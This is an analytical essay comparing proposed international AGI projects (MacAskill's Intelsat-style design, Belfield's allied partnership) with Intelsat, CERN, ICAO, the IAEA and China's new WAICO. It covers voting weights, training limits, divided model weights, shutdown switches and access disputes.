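People usually compare a joint AGI project to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought objects that people will probably use AGI mostly for business, not for war or pure science. Communications satellites were also mainly commercial, yet governments valued them for strategic reasons. Intelsat therefore shows that several governments can build such a technology together and largely achieve their goals.

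MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that the United States did better by sharing than it would have done alone. No foreign government forced it to share. They expect a joint AI project to give the United States researchers and equipment from its allies, more influence over how other countries develop AI, and greater legitimacy abroad. Its allies would get access to the most advanced systems and some say in how the project ran them.

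This part of the argument depends on what the American government wants. In the 1960s it wanted to win over other countries, so sharing satellites was part of the aim. A government that wanted AGI mainly for military superiority would gain less from sharing it.

The proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI" recommends copying three features of the 1964 agreements: votes weighted in favour of the United States, with larger majorities for important decisions; a small founding group; and provisional terms. It argues for moving quickly because AGI might arrive within five years, and because a less desirable arrangement might otherwise be set up first. A joint project could also influence what developers build by paying for safe AI applications, guaranteeing them a market and prohibiting dangerous ones. The proposal compares this to the US government's preference for satellites that poor countries could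 afford to use. But Intelsat's founders had to choose between a few types of satellite, whereas an AI project would have to make such choices again with every new model.

MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that governments should build AGI together, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. They also leave open who should join, how to divide the votes and benefits, and how to enforce the rules.

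### MacAskill's design

MacAskill describes his 2026 design as a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. He tentatively favours an international project for two main reasons. A temporary monopoly on AGI would let its developers slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking them. Shared control would make it harder for one country to use superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to dominate the rest.

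Nine countries would found the organisation. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because they are important to the chip industry. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would refuse it, and he leaves Taiwan out so that China might join later. Both could become ordinary members. He acknowledges that this group does not represent most of the world's people, but thinks a broader one may not be feasible.

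Members would invest in the project in return for shares, which would also determine their votes. Forethought divides the shares as follows:

- 52 per cent for the United States;
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together, or just under 2 per cent each on average;
- 10 per cent for countries that follow the project's rules, half divided equally between countries and half by population;
- 23 per cent for later members and companies to buy, although companies would have no votes.

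The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would include which company to hire, what principles the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. For these decisions, MacAskill's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The difference could decide whether the allies have any real power. Suppose that companies bought 22 per cent of the shares and only the other 78 per cent carried votes. The United States, with 52 per cent of all shares, would hold exactly two-thirds of the votes and could take major decisions alone under the draft treaty. Under the rule in the summary, it would still need five other founders, so any four founders could block a major decision, however few shares they held. In the Intelsat of 1964, blocking something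 the United States wanted took at least five members.

Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations unless the organisation approved. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the limit is roughly fifty times higher. Inspectors would also check that developers were not making the model able to meaningfully automate AI research. MacAskill summarises this as a ban on all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty is milder, because it allows supervised exceptions and lets the organisation change the limit.

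The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks it would be worth it because a project far ahead of its competitors could pause and resume development without being overtaken.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six of the nine to agree. MacAskill's main fear is that the United States might seize the data centres once the project had produced AGI.

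This protection has gaps. The proposal as written would let six other founders unlock the weights without the United States, which the US government would be unlikely to accept. A computer also normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so dividing them protects a stored copy better than a model in daily use.

If countries outside the organisation respected the training limit and did not attack its members, they would receive some of the profits, cheap access to certain models through the project's servers, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would stop trading in AI products with countries that broke the rules.

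### What the design takes from Intelsat

| Provision | Source in Intelsat | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Small founding group, with others joining later | Yes | Chip production and shared intelligence decide who founds it, not telephone traffic |
| American majority | Yes, until 1973 | The US share is 52%, instead of starting at 61% and falling as members join |
| Larger majority for major decisions | Yes | The rule that counts founders equally is closer to Intelsat's rules of 1973 |
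| Private companies do the technical work | Yes | The companies already own the leading technology |
| Provisional terms | Yes | The deadline depends on when AGI arrives |
| Limit on training outside the project | Only in part | Intelsat's members had no comparable duty to stop their own companies |
| Divided weights and shutdown switches | No | Intelsat gave members technical information |
| Benefits for non-members | Only in part | Non-members could use Intelsat's satellites but received no share of its profits |

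The closest parallel to the training limit is the American policy of 1965 against helping Intelsat's commercial rivals. The United States could enforce that policy through its control of rockets, without anyone having to search members' territory for secret satellites. MacAskill's AGI project would have to find large training runs, including those of its own members' companies, so it would need inspectors much like those in the proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

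The proposal departs even more clearly from Intelsat on the security of the weights. A country that learned how an Intelsat satellite worked still needed factories and a rocket to use that knowledge, while one that obtained a model's weights would need only computers. MacAskill therefore reverses Intelsat's approach by keeping the most valuable information from every member. This is sensible, but it removes access to the underlying technology, which MacAskill and Hadshar say was one of the two main benefits European governments gained from Intelsat. The other was a say in how to run the system, so the allies' votes would matter more in an AGI project than they did in Intelsat.

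### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield also proposed a joint project, but the allies would probably have no votes in it. His partnership would include the United States, European allies, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. He mentions Intelsat only in passing and prefers the model of the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which the United States and its allies developed the F-35 warplane. Partners fall into three tiers according to how much they pay, and their tier determines how much technology they receive, which contracts they may bid for and how soon they get their aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

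Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners. He thinks it would reject formal voting because it might be outvoted or the project might deadlock. Intelsat's 1964 voting rules largely dealt with both dangers. Belfield may still be right about what Washington would accept today, but Intelsat's history does not show that giving allies votes is incompatible with American leadership.

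The allies' influence would come from their ability to leave. Governments would begin with a pilot project and then decide, about every one to two years, whether to pay for the next generation of computers. A dissatisfied ally could withdraw before the next payment. This would give allies some influence early on, but less once they depended on the project's models.

Under Belfield's proposal, chip makers would sell their newest products first to the partnership, and perhaps later only to the partnership. The proposal would not ban private companies from training frontier models, and they could join the partnership, adapt its models or train smaller ones on older chips. For a company that wanted to compete at the frontier, the result might be much the same as a ban, but a few governments could enforce the restriction through the chip supply, without having to detect every large training run.

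Belfield would also put the computers in the United States, under the protection of its security services. He argues that spreading them across several countries would cost more and make them harder to secure. In one experiment, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. MacAskill accepts some of these drawbacks because he wants the allies to be able to stop the United States from taking over. His version is harder than Belfield's to protect from foreign spies, but easier to protect from the government that hosts most of the project.

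### Allies' access in June 2026

The United States already decides which foreigners may use the most advanced American models, without any joint project. Its order of 12 June 2026 applied to foreign nationals wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees, and led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries. British users lost access along with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

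The company said the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, but it disputed how serious this was.

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore it to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). These were more than 100 companies based in the United States and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone until 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

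The settlement was between one government and one company. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the US government had approved, at the administration's request.

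A joint project might not have prevented the shutdown. The partners in Belfield's proposal could have expected a warning, but the United States would still have made the final decision. MacAskill's draft treaty counts deploying a model as a major decision but does not mention withdrawing one. Read literally, it would let the United States withdraw a model using only its own 52 per cent of the votes. American export law would still apply to companies and data centres in the United States, as it did to satellite technology under Intelsat. Allies who wanted reliable access would need a specific promise from the United States not to use its export controls to cut them off, or to do so only with other members' consent.

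### Military value

Intelsat could remain civilian because armed forces built their own satellites. AGI would be much harder to separate into civilian and military uses, because a model that can find flaws in software for a company can also find them for an army.

Forethought accepts that military uses would make the United States less willing to share, and that the law might prevent sharing even if governments agreed to it. It suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes, or giving a few founders full access to the technology and later members less. More hopefully, it adds that AI might become good enough to monitor models for misuse, or that its defensive uses might develop before the most dangerous offensive ones.

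A smaller membership would reduce the problem but would also leave out most of the countries that made Intelsat a global organisation. Even the Five Eyes would need to agree on military use. The draft treaty has no separate rule on when a member's armed forces may use the project's models. This is a serious omission, since the members with the strongest armies would gain most from leaving the question open.

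### Companies that are already ahead

The US government created Comsat before AT&T had a commercial satellite system to lose. Governments had also regulated telephone networks for decades by then, but they had been seriously involved with AGI for perhaps a year or two when MacAskill and Hadshar wrote. Both expect that involvement to grow because of AI's energy needs, military importance and risks, but are unsure when.

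Since then, the companies have become even harder to push aside. Comsat's share sale raised the equivalent of about $2 billion today, whereas in May 2026 investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion, as Bove notes. Belfield thinks nationalisation very unlikely, because the government would have to either pay trillions of dollars or seize the companies and face years of lawsuits. He would instead let the companies profit from the partnership.

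MacAskill would offer companies contracts, larger training runs and the chance to buy shares. The companies that won the main contracts might welcome this, but the others would have to stop developing frontier models in return for non-voting shares. AT&T got a better deal, because its stake in Comsat gave it a say in choosing the directors and it gave up only a plan. The June 2026 order shows that the US government can stop a company from offering a model, but not that it could make several companies stop training new ones for years.

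### Dependence on allied suppliers

Forethought argues that American dependence on foreign chip suppliers makes a joint project more attractive to the United States, though the stronger position this gives its allies may also slow the negotiations. That dependence could end if the United States developed its own chip industry or acquired enough chips.

MacAskill suggests the allies form a coalition before they approach Washington, as European governments did in 1963. They could threaten to withhold chips and machines, supply China instead, or start their own project. Belfield imagines a rival project combining Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He doubts it would go ahead, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States to defend them against China.

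MacAskill admits that many such threats seem far-fetched at present. But he thinks governments might accept large economic losses to be included if they believed that AGI was near and that whoever built it first could leave them powerless. If they expected AI to be only as important as electricity or the internet, sharing the cost would be a stronger reason to cooperate. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders expect the more dramatic outcome, but he thinks they probably will not.

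If the allies are in a stronger position than in 1964, his division of the votes is surprisingly unfavourable to them. The other founders of Intelsat began with 39 per cent, while the other founders of the AGI project would get 15. The shutdown switches, the divided weights and the rule requiring six founders' consent partly compensate for this. An ally that gave up those protections in the negotiations would get a worse deal than the Europeans accepted when they had almost no satellite technology.

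### A lead that may grow

Intelsat's provisional terms worked because both sides expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought recognises that with AI, the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control if its lead is growing.

The allies would also have reason to worry that the United States might agree to renegotiate and later have no incentive to offer them better terms. If AGI could do most AI research, the country that controlled it might need far fewer foreign researchers. It might also use AGI to replace foreign chip suppliers. In 1971 the United States still needed other countries to send their calls through Intelsat, but it might not need comparable help after building AGI.

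The draft treaty makes this problem worse. It requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's development, or in 2045 if that comes first. The allies could therefore be negotiating when they had the least to offer. The draft also does not specify what happens if the talks fail. If the provisional terms stayed in force, as Intelsat's did, the United States would benefit again.

The shutdown switches and divided weights could give the allies the bargaining power that Europe expected from its growing space industry, but only if the United States could not disable them. The allies would be safer still if they settled the permanent voting rules at the start, while American companies still needed the allies' chips and machines, and left less important matters for later. If competitors kept catching up with the American companies, a promise to renegotiate would be more credible, much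 as it was in 1964.

### Would sharing lead to leaks?

Every additional partner gives spies more people and buildings to target. MacAskill lists this among the disadvantages of an international project compared with a purely American one. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. But several other spies were American, so excluding foreigners would not have kept the project secret.

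Belfield replies that the United States already shares military intelligence and weapons technology with its closest allies. A government project could also be more secure than private companies. According to a scale from the research organisation RAND, no AI company in 2024 could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees from stealing its models, let alone a hostile state. Protection against states might require intrusive background checks, windowless offices and a ban on personal phones. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make hiring harder.

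The risk of leaks also depends on what the partners share. A country can vote on a project's decisions and use its models through a server without holding the weights. Belfield suggests that licensed companies in each country might receive copies of the weights, which is much riskier, and he would want inspectors to monitor those copies as they monitor nuclear fuel. The risk of leaks is therefore a good argument against sharing weights widely, but a weaker one against giving allies votes.

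### Would leaving out China provoke a race?

The Soviet Union's absence did Intelsat little harm, but China could do far more harm by staying out of an AGI project, since it might take risks to catch up or try to sabotage the project. MacAskill accepts that a UN-led project would be more likely to include China. He prefers one led by a group of democracies because he thinks a UN project would be less feasible and would have to make more concessions to authoritarian governments.

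His answer is to reward countries for staying behind. China could join later, or receive benefits as a non-member if it kept to the training limit. But the benefits look small for a country that may be able to build AGI itself. If every country qualified, China, with about a sixth of the world's population, would get roughly 0.9 per cent of the shares from the pool reserved for qualifying countries. It could buy more as a member, but the United States would still hold a majority.

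Belfield would exclude China from the partnership because he considers the danger of espionage too great. He argues that China would still have less to fear from a joint project than from an American one, since the United States would find it hard to plan a surprise attack without its partners noticing. The partnership could also tell China when a large training run would take place and share edited results of its safety tests. These are reasonable answers to the fear of a sudden attack, but they would do much less to reassure a government that fears permanent inferiority, because the partnership would continue to deny China the best chips.

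### Would one project hold too much power?

A single project would give its managers control over a technology that several companies now compete to develop. It might also be slow and bureaucratic, and if its approach to safety was wrong, no competitor would be trying a different one. MacAskill's main doubts about the idea include the concentration of power and poor decision-making, especially compared with well-regulated private development.

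Belfield replies that control of AI is already highly concentrated. He estimates the partnership would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. He also contrasts it with the Manhattan Project, whose funding the US government hid from Congress and even from the vice president. Several parliaments would have to debate an allied project before paying for it, and the partners could object if an American president tried to misuse it. He still wants strong supervision by Congress and the courts.

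MacAskill would add a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any one country or person. The founders would need a way to check this, but he does not explain how they could. His other safeguards rely less on trust. For example, half of the project's computing power would be outside the US, so the allies would still have it if the US government seized every data centre on its own territory.

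## CERN and the International Civil Aviation Organization as comparison cases

Some features of the IAEA and Intelsat may be particular to those two cases. Advocates of an AI body also cite the CERN physics laboratory and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets safety standards for international flights. Governments founded CERN and ICAO between 1944 and 1954, so they faced some of the same Cold War divisions. We can compare all four institutions by asking who negotiated them, who could join and with what vote, and who got the technology and on what terms.

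### Equal votes and unequal bills at CERN

On 15 February 1952, European governments agreed in Geneva to set up a provisional council to plan the joint laboratory that became CERN. Twelve countries approved a permanent convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, according to the conference record on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website. Eleven were Western European, and the twelfth was Yugoslavia, a communist state outside the Soviet bloc. The convention came into force on 29 September 1954.

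Countries that had taken part in CERN's provisional council had a right to join, while any other country needed the consent of every member (*Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, British foreign ministry edition, 1960). Countries that joined after 1954 also had to pay towards what the others had already spent on construction.

Each member had one vote on CERN's governing council but paid according to its national income, up to a limit of 25 per cent of the basic budget. France and Britain each paid 23.84 per cent at first, West Germany 17.70 and Italy 10.20, while Greece paid 0.97. Two-thirds of all members had to agree to appoint a director or to later change the scale of contributions. The eight smallest contributors could therefore outvote the four largest on these questions, although the eight paid only 24 per cent of the costs.

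The large countries could accept this because the convention limited what the others could make them pay for. It named the two particle accelerators that CERN would build and gave their approximate energies. Any additional programme needed a two-thirds vote, but no member had to contribute to it, and only contributors could vote on how to run it. Changing the convention required every member's agreement. CERN's main contributors relied on these limits, whereas the United States relied on its votes to control how Intelsat spent its money.

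They also had some influence over whether the laboratory came into existence. Switzerland, as the host, and at least six other countries had to ratify the convention, and together the ratifying countries had to account for 75 per cent of the contributions. If either Britain or France had stayed out, all the other countries except Greece would have had to ratify.

### Why CERN could publish its results

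CERN's founding convention confined it to "pure scientific and fundamental" research, barred it from military work and required it to make its results public. The amended *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* retains both the military ban and the publication rule.

CERN's members gave up little by publishing their results. The accelerators would study particles at energies far above those in a reactor or a bomb, so the results had no obvious military use and no immediate commercial use. The accelerators were the expensive part, and nobody could reproduce one by reading a scientific paper. Membership still benefited a country's scientists, who could use the accelerators and train at the laboratory.

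CERN's convention let any member government withhold information if sharing it would harm its security. Britain, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1952, could join without revealing anything about its weapons. CERN's own openness is therefore weak evidence of whether governments will share technology that they consider militarily important.

### What "CERN for AI" could mean

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different projects. Ho and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for their AI Safety Project, which would research ways to reduce risks. In February 2025 the European Commission used the phrase for a plan to build large computing centres that European scientists and companies could share. A more ambitious version would have governments train frontier models in a public laboratory.

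CERN's openness would suit much of the safety research. A safety laboratory could usually publish a better way to test models without giving anyone a dangerous capability, though it might have to withhold methods of defeating a model's safeguards. Its main problem would be getting access to the models it studies, since they would belong to companies, whereas CERN owns its accelerators. Ho and colleagues warn that the laboratory might not get enough access, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work would have the most effect.

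Private competition makes this problem worse. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. CERN's founders did not have to outbid companies for physicists or build a better accelerator than companies already had.

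A public laboratory that trained frontier models would have to choose between being as open as CERN and keeping control of its models. If it published the model weights, a ban on military work would bind its own staff but not the armies that downloaded the models. If it kept the weights secret, its members would have to agree on who could use the models and for what, as in MacAskill's proposal for a joint AGI project. CERN's convention is no guide to making that agreement, because its founders had no such secret to manage.

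### The Chicago conference of 1944

The United States took a much more inclusive approach to civil aviation than it later took to satellites. In September 1944 it invited 53 governments to a conference in Chicago. The conference opened on 1 November with 52 countries taking part, including the United States. According to ICAO's history, they had four rival plans to consider: one each from the United States, Britain and Canada, and a joint one from Australia and New Zealand. The plans ranged from almost unregulated competition to putting all international air services under international control.

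The main dispute was between the United States and Britain. American airlines had kept flying during the war, while nearly all European ones had stopped or were operating at a minimal level. The United States wanted "freedom in the air", meaning broad rights for airlines to fly to other countries, while Britain wanted "order in the air", with an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. By 20 November the talks had reached an impasse, and Roosevelt and Churchill exchanged telegrams without settling the dispute.

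The conference left the dispute out of the main treaty. Governments that wanted to exchange flying rights widely could sign separate agreements, and the rest could bargain country by country. Technical committees had made good progress on subjects such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. According to [Re]Group Playbook, the American delegate Fiorello La Guardia joked to reporters, "Gentlemen, everybody is against bad weather." Delegates signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, known as the Chicago Convention, on 7 December.

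The Chicago conference took 37 days, although Britain, Canada and the United States had been discussing the subject since 1942. Its speed weakens Forethought's argument that Intelsat was quick because few countries negotiated it. The conference included far more countries but finished sooner because its members were willing to leave out what they could not agree on. Intelsat's founders had to agree on money and control because they were setting up a business together.

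The Soviet Union refused to attend the 1944 Chicago conference on civil aviation. Its official reason was the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which it accused of hostile policies. TIME reported that its six delegates had already reached Winnipeg when they turned back. Historians have suggested other reasons, including the weakness of Soviet civil aviation and Moscow's wish to keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace.

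The other countries left a seat on the International Civil Aviation Organization's council empty for the Soviet Union, which did not join until 1970. Its absence for a quarter of a century did not stop airlines elsewhere from using common standards. An AI body could also hold a seat for China, but it would probably suffer more from China's absence, because Chinese AI models can be used in countries that no Chinese airline serves.

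### A provisional organisation and an elected council

The delegates expected ratification to take years, so they also signed an interim agreement creating a provisional organisation. It came into being on 6 June 1945, according to ICAO. The permanent convention needed 26 ratifications and came into force on 4 April 1947, after Spain supplied the last one in March. According to ICAO, staff, property and working methods passed to the new organisation, and some clerks kept their old rubber stamps after cutting off the "P" for "Provisional".

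ICAO's interim agreement could last no more than three years, while Intelsat's interim agreements had no such limit. Delay also gave no country in ICAO an advantage like the one the United States had in Intelsat, because each member already had one vote in the provisional organisation and the permanent treaty was ready to ratify.

ICAO's Assembly, in which all members have one vote, elects its Council. The original Council had 21 members. Under the treaty published in FCDO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953), the Assembly must give adequate representation to three groups:

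- states of chief importance in air transport;
- other states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation;
- states that ensure representation of every major region.

ICAO's rule for choosing its Council resembles the later formula for the IAEA's Board of Governors, because both favour leading countries without naming them. But the outgoing IAEA Board chooses the most advanced members of the next Board, while ICAO's leading states have to win an election. The first Council election, held in Chicago, gave seven seats to Latin American countries and none to India. Norway and Cuba both offered to give up their seats, and India took Cuba's.

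The ICAO Council can adopt technical standards by a two-thirds vote, without amending the treaty. A standard takes effect within three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all member states object. This is a faster way to change rules than the IAEA Statute or CERN's convention provides.

### Access to airspace in return for meeting standards

The Chicago Convention recognises every country's complete control over its own airspace. An airline needs a country's permission to run a scheduled service there. Countries must recognise the safety certificates of one another's aircraft and crews, but only if the rules for issuing them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

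A government that cannot or will not meet a standard may opt out by notifying ICAO, which tells every other member. If one of its aircraft does not meet an airworthiness standard, its certificate must list each way it falls short. The aircraft may still fly at home, but it can enter another country only with that country's permission.

The treaty also has formal penalties. The Council can settle disputes between members, subject to appeal. If it finds that an airline is defying a final decision, all members must close their airspace to that airline. The Assembly must suspend the vote of a government that fails to meet its duties in a dispute. These penalties do not apply to the most sensitive aircraft, because the treaty excludes those in military, customs and police service. It also leaves members free to act in wartime.

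### Audits and what follows a bad result

The treaty did not provide for inspectors to check whether governments enforced the standards. ICAO began compulsory audits of its members only in 1999, more than half a century after the Chicago conference. The auditors examine a country's regulator rather than its airlines. They check whether the country has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a sound system for licensing airlines, and whether it corrects the problems it finds.

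ICAO publishes the results of its audits and issues a special warning, called a significant safety concern, when a regulator allows airlines to operate below the minimum standards. It cannot ground the airlines itself, so other governments decide what to do, and those with large markets have the most influence. The United States has assessed foreign regulators since 1992, before ICAO's audits began. If a country fails the assessment, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States. The European Union has published its own list of banned airlines since 2006.

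In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's aviation regulator, and Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO issued a public warning in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand in December. The Thai government created a new regulator and made its international airlines requalify for their licences. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The auditors supplied the evidence, and the threat of losing business gave Thailand a reason to act on it. Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries' AI regulation relies on the same combination.

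In October 2026 ICAO reported that countries' enforcement of the rules for flying aircraft was still "inconsistent" (CAPA, *ICAO proposes solutions to improve enforcement of the 'Rules of the Air'*, 2026). Its legal committee suggested written guidance and a platform for countries to report suspected violations to one another. A month earlier, ICAO's legal director, Michal Gill, had complained that disputes over closed airspace and the shooting down of aircraft were taking time from work on standards (CAPA, *ICAO director of legal affairs*, 2026). An AI body that included both the United States and China could expect similar distractions.

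### Which patterns recur

| | IAEA | Intelsat | CERN | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary stage | Preparatory Commission, 1956–1957 | Interim agreements, 1964–1973 | Planning council, 1952–1954 | Provisional organisation, 1945–1947 |
| Votes | One each | Weighted by investment | One each | One each |
| Protection for leading states | Reserved seats on the Board of Governors | American majority and veto | Capped contributions and a fixed programme | Council seats for the main air transport states |
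| Benefit of joining | Nuclear material and assistance | A say in the system, a return on capital and rights to inventions | Use of the accelerators | Recognition of aircraft and crew certificates abroad |
| Limits on technology | Peaceful use, with inspection | Free use of inventions only in Intelsat's own system at first | None on CERN's results | None in the convention |

All four bodies had a preliminary stage, but only Intelsat used it to postpone a decision about who would control the organization. The other three used it mainly to prepare for a permanent body. An AI agreement called "provisional" could serve either purpose, so its founders would need to say which terms they meant to renegotiate.

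Leading states also got some protection in every case, though at CERN it was financial and did not include reserved seats. Only Intelsat used weighted voting. CERN's members also paid very different amounts, so unequal contributions do not explain the difference. At Intelsat, one country supplied most of the money and could have built the system without the others. The United States may be in a similar position in a joint AI project, so equal votes would be harder to obtain there than in a body that only set standards.

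Each organisation offered a benefit for joining, but the IAEA's was weak because countries could get nuclear material elsewhere. ICAO's is stronger because an airline that wants to fly to Japan needs Japan's permission, which no other country can provide. For AI, permission to sell in a large market might be a similarly strong incentive.

Of the four bodies, the IAEA and Intelsat restricted technology, and both dealt with equipment or knowledge that had military value. CERN avoided the need for restrictions by choosing a harmless subject. ICAO avoided it by regulating how aircraft flew between countries and letting governments and companies decide who could buy the aircraft.

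### The case for aviation over the nuclear model

Interest in an "ICAO for AI" grew in 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, credits ICAO with helping to reduce accident rates by replacing a patchwork of national rules. She also cites CERN as a model of shared science. On 17 September, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (The Straits Times, *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*).

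Pablo Angulo Troconis and Claire Melamed make a more detailed case in *Look to the Skies*, an essay in [Re]Group Playbook. They argue that governments kept nuclear technology secret from the start, whereas AI, like aviation, is already part of everyday life. They propose copying the Chicago compromise, with all countries negotiating common safety rules for AI and smaller groups dealing with disputes over export controls and access to computing power.

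They also want AI companies to adopt aviation's approach to accidents. Investigators look for the causes of an accident without assigning legal blame, so pilots and airlines have less reason to hide mistakes. Regulators can still punish gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. AI companies might report failures more readily under similar rules, and a common way of classifying incidents would let countries compare them. This part of the proposal could be useful even if governments never agreed on inspections or limits.

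Critics often object that international rules take too long. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* cites UN talks on cyber security, which began in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. ICAO's rules avoid some of this delay because its Council can adopt standards without unanimous consent. Under similar rules for AI, experts would still have to agree on what the standards should contain. Ho and colleagues doubt that an AI standards body could keep up with the technology.

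The main reason to doubt the aviation model is that AI can cross a border without officials seeing it. A government can refuse an unsafe aircraft permission to land, and it can try to block an AI service that runs on a foreign company's servers. But it can do little about published weights that its citizens have already downloaded, and refusing to certify a model would not protect it from a cyberattack carried out by that model. Angulo Troconis and Melamed argue that AI is too easy to copy for nuclear-style verification to work. That ease of copying also counts against their own aviation model, since ICAO's standards depend on other countries being able to keep an aircraft out. Chinese developers' open models already run in applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, as The Indian Express notes, so an agreement among Western countries would not cover them.

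The Chicago compromise may also be harder to repeat for AI. Britain and the United States could agree on weather reports while competing for passengers, because neither gained from the other's crashes. But a company or country may lose its lead in AI if a safety rule delays a powerful model, so safety and competition are harder to negotiate separately. Like Trager and colleagues' scheme, an AI agreement that copied ICAO's military exemption would also fail to cover the systems that worry rival governments most.

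## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN talks of 2026

China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, while researchers were debating which older institution to copy. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, but the United States did not join. In September, Norway and Finland called on UN members to consider a different institution. Neither the United States nor China signed their appeal.

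### A founding in under a year

The Chinese government proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. President Xi Jinping promoted it that November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea. In June 2026 his government was still inviting all countries to take part, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

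The founders wanted different things from the organization. President Vladimir Putin backed the plan in February 2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax's report *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. His deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said membership would help Russia promote its AI products and expertise in foreign markets. Kazakhstan hoped to learn from other countries and narrow its technological gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. The Kazakh government put the document online for public comment until 15 July, the day before the signing.

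Less than twelve months passed between China's proposal for WAICO and the signing. The same process took two years and ten months for the IAEA and three years and three months for Intelsat. One reason for WAICO's speed may be that China did not need its main rival's consent, whereas the IAEA's founders had to find terms that both superpowers would accept. But China was still setting WAICO up four months after the signing, while Intelsat's agreements took effect on the day they opened for signature.

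### What the signatories agreed to

The fullest official account, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI and to keep the technology "beneficial, safe and fair".

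One of WAICO's objectives is to increase access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement by the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries. WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help different AI systems work together and support open-source development.

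Kazakhstan's summary of the agreement refers to developing AI "exclusively" for civilian purposes. This could mean that members must keep WAICO's help out of military projects, as the IAEA Statute requires for nuclear assistance. It could also mean only that WAICO will not deal with military AI, leaving members free to develop it elsewhere. The official announcements mention no inspectors who could enforce the stricter requirement.

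The announcements from China, Russia and Kazakhstan also leave out how members will vote, what governing bodies WAICO will have, who will pay for it and how many countries must approve the agreement before it takes effect. The agreement may cover these points. Russia's foreign ministry has published it, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру.

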